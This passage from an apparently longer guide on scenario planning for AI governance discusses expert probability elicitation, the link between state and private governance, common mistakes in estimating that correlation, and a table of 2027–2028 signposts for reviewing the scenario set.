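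Asking a dozen people for three numbers each would take an afternoon or two. McCaslin and colleagues, by contrast, held more than 20 interviews and wrote 75 forecasting questions, and they consider the labour a main drawback of their method. But a panel of a dozen is too small to support fine distinctions.

Disagreement between the experts is often more useful than their average. The planner in the first case gives strong private governance an overall chance of 0.50, and the planner in the second gives it 0.41, so the two would seem to agree if the writer asked only about private governance. But when the writer asks how likely it is under a weak state, one says one third and the other says 0.05. Averaging their views would produce a gain of about 0.58, which neither planner believes.

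Some of this disagreement may only be about words. Saeri and colleagues ran their survey in rounds partly so that people who had misunderstood a definition could correct their answers. If the two sides still disagree once the definitions are clear, the writer can ask each what evidence would change its mind. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests going further and filling in the other person's model with your own probabilities, since people find it easier to correct a flawed model than to build one. A sceptic might then notice that their own account leaves out a private benefit to companies, such as fewer lawsuits.

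The two sides may still look to different evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that the questions most informative to people worried about AI mostly differed from those most informative to sceptics, so settling one group's uncertainties would often fail to persuade the other. For the private axis, the writer should track both whether audits survive the defeat of a federal bill, which a sceptic might wait to see, and whether a cloud company ever cuts off a careless developer, which an optimist might care about more.

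### Mistakes that change the answer

Four errors can make the two kinds of governance look more closely linked than they are, or hide a change in the link.

The first mistake is to count a hybrid of regulation and self-governance on both axes. A sign of this is that both scores jump on the day a law takes effect, even though no company has changed its policy. Assigning each provision to one axis, based on who punishes a breach, prevents this double counting.

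Scoring promises as conduct has a similar effect, because promises have followed politics more closely than sacrifices have. An expert thinking of promises might therefore give probabilities close to the second case, while one thinking of conduct might give probabilities closer to the first. One sign of this mistake is a private score that rises at summits but stays flat when a company delays a valuable model. If the experts mostly cite pledges, the writer should ask them again about sacrifices that outsiders could see.

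A writer can also mistake a shared cause for dependence. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a method for finding consistent scenarios. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, often from −3 to +3. A scenario is consistent if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total score from the other factors. In the paper's example, five people influence one another's opinions, and only 2 of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray, who are both influenced by Helen, hold the same opinion although neither influences the other directly.

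A serious accident could play Helen's role in AI governance. Suppose an accident has a 0.5 chance of happening. State and private governance each have a 0.8 chance of becoming strong if it happens and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't, and neither affects the other. Their correlation is still 0.36. To detect a common cause like this, the writer can ask for the conditional probabilities twice, once assuming an accident and once assuming none. In this example, the correlation would be zero both times.

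The source of a correlation matters to an official who expects a new law to make companies more careful, because in this example the law wouldn't do so. It also matters if the scenario set already has an axis for accidents. With that axis held fixed, private governance would vary freely and pass the third test more easily than the overall correlation suggests. The source doesn't affect the count of mixed worlds.

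Finally, a writer may treat today's correlation between private and state governance as permanent. One sign of this mistake is that the two rise and fall together in every story, even though the stories differ in almost everything else. The AI record covers only a few years and two presidents, and the correlation could change if courts began to award large damages or if governments took over the most powerful models. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) builds on Weimer-Jehle's method by applying shocks to the experts' scores to see which scenarios stay consistent when the world departs from what the experts described. With only three probabilities, a writer can do this by hand, varying each one between the experts' own low and high values and checking whether the best design changes. If it does, the choice is provisional and needs a review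 date.

### When to look again

The writer should decide in advance what would change the design, because a specific threshold is much easier to argue about than whether private governance "matters". Suppose the extra scenarios reduce the planner's payoff by 0.5 points. The gain in the example is 5 times the chance of the private-only world, so that world is worth describing only if its chance is at least 0.10. If the chance of a weak state is 0.6, the chance of strong private governance given a weak state must be at least one in six.

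Several known dates will bring evidence on that question. The review at the end of 2027 is a suggestion.

| Date | What to check | Sign that private governance varies on its own | Sign that it follows the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | The six companies' auditors and first board reviews under the White House Accord | Auditors can see internal records and publish their findings | Companies name auditors but keep the terms secret |
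| During 2027 | Insurance and loan terms that listed developers disclose | An insurer or lender makes its terms depend on safety practices | Cover shrinks and nobody asks for safeguards |
| End of 2027 | The first year of the new Congress | A federal bill fails and strict audits continue | A federal bill fails and companies narrow the audits |
| During 2028 | The first compulsory audits in Illinois and California's criteria for voluntary ones | Developers also buy audits that no law requires | Developers buy only the compulsory audits |

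The January deadlines should move the estimate only slightly, because hiring an auditor is cheap and the new Congress will be watching. The check at the end of 2027 could move it much more. Suppose a federal bill fails, and the writer gives strict audits a 0.8 chance of continuing for a year if private governance is strong and a 0.2 chance if it is weak. The chance of strong private governance under a weak state would then rise from one third to two thirds if the audits continue, and fall to about 0.11 if they lapse. The failed bill would also make a weak state more likely, but even if that chance had risen to 0.8, the private-only world would have a probability of only about 0.09 after a lapse, and the writer could drop it.

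Some evidence, including the early signs of the two mixed worlds, will arrive at times the writer can't know in advance. Mengesha and colleagues recommend agreeing on such signposts beforehand and repeating the analysis whenever one appears. Abdelwahed and colleagues observe that repeating a whole scenario exercise is rarely practical, but the writer can ask the same experts the three probability questions again within a few days.

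Someone has to watch for these events. *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) describes how the US Defense Logistics Agency did it. Each quarter, 15 experts judged the relevance of about 20 signals in each of five categories, then debated the 20 to 30 most relevant with managers. A small scenario team could manage with far fewer signals, perhaps one or two for each world.

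Signals that fit none of the scenarios deserve particular attention because they may mean the set of scenarios is wrong, but people tend to explain them away. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a submarine captain who heard explosions at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 and assumed a crew was blasting a new road. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may be a signal of this kind, since it is hard to place on either axis. If similar cases follow, a writer may need to score state pressure against private limits as well as for them.

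One surprising quarter shouldn't be enough to redesign the set, because planners can't compare results over time when the axes change. The writer could wait until two reviews in a row put the private-only world on the other side of 0.10, unless something as large as a new federal law happens.
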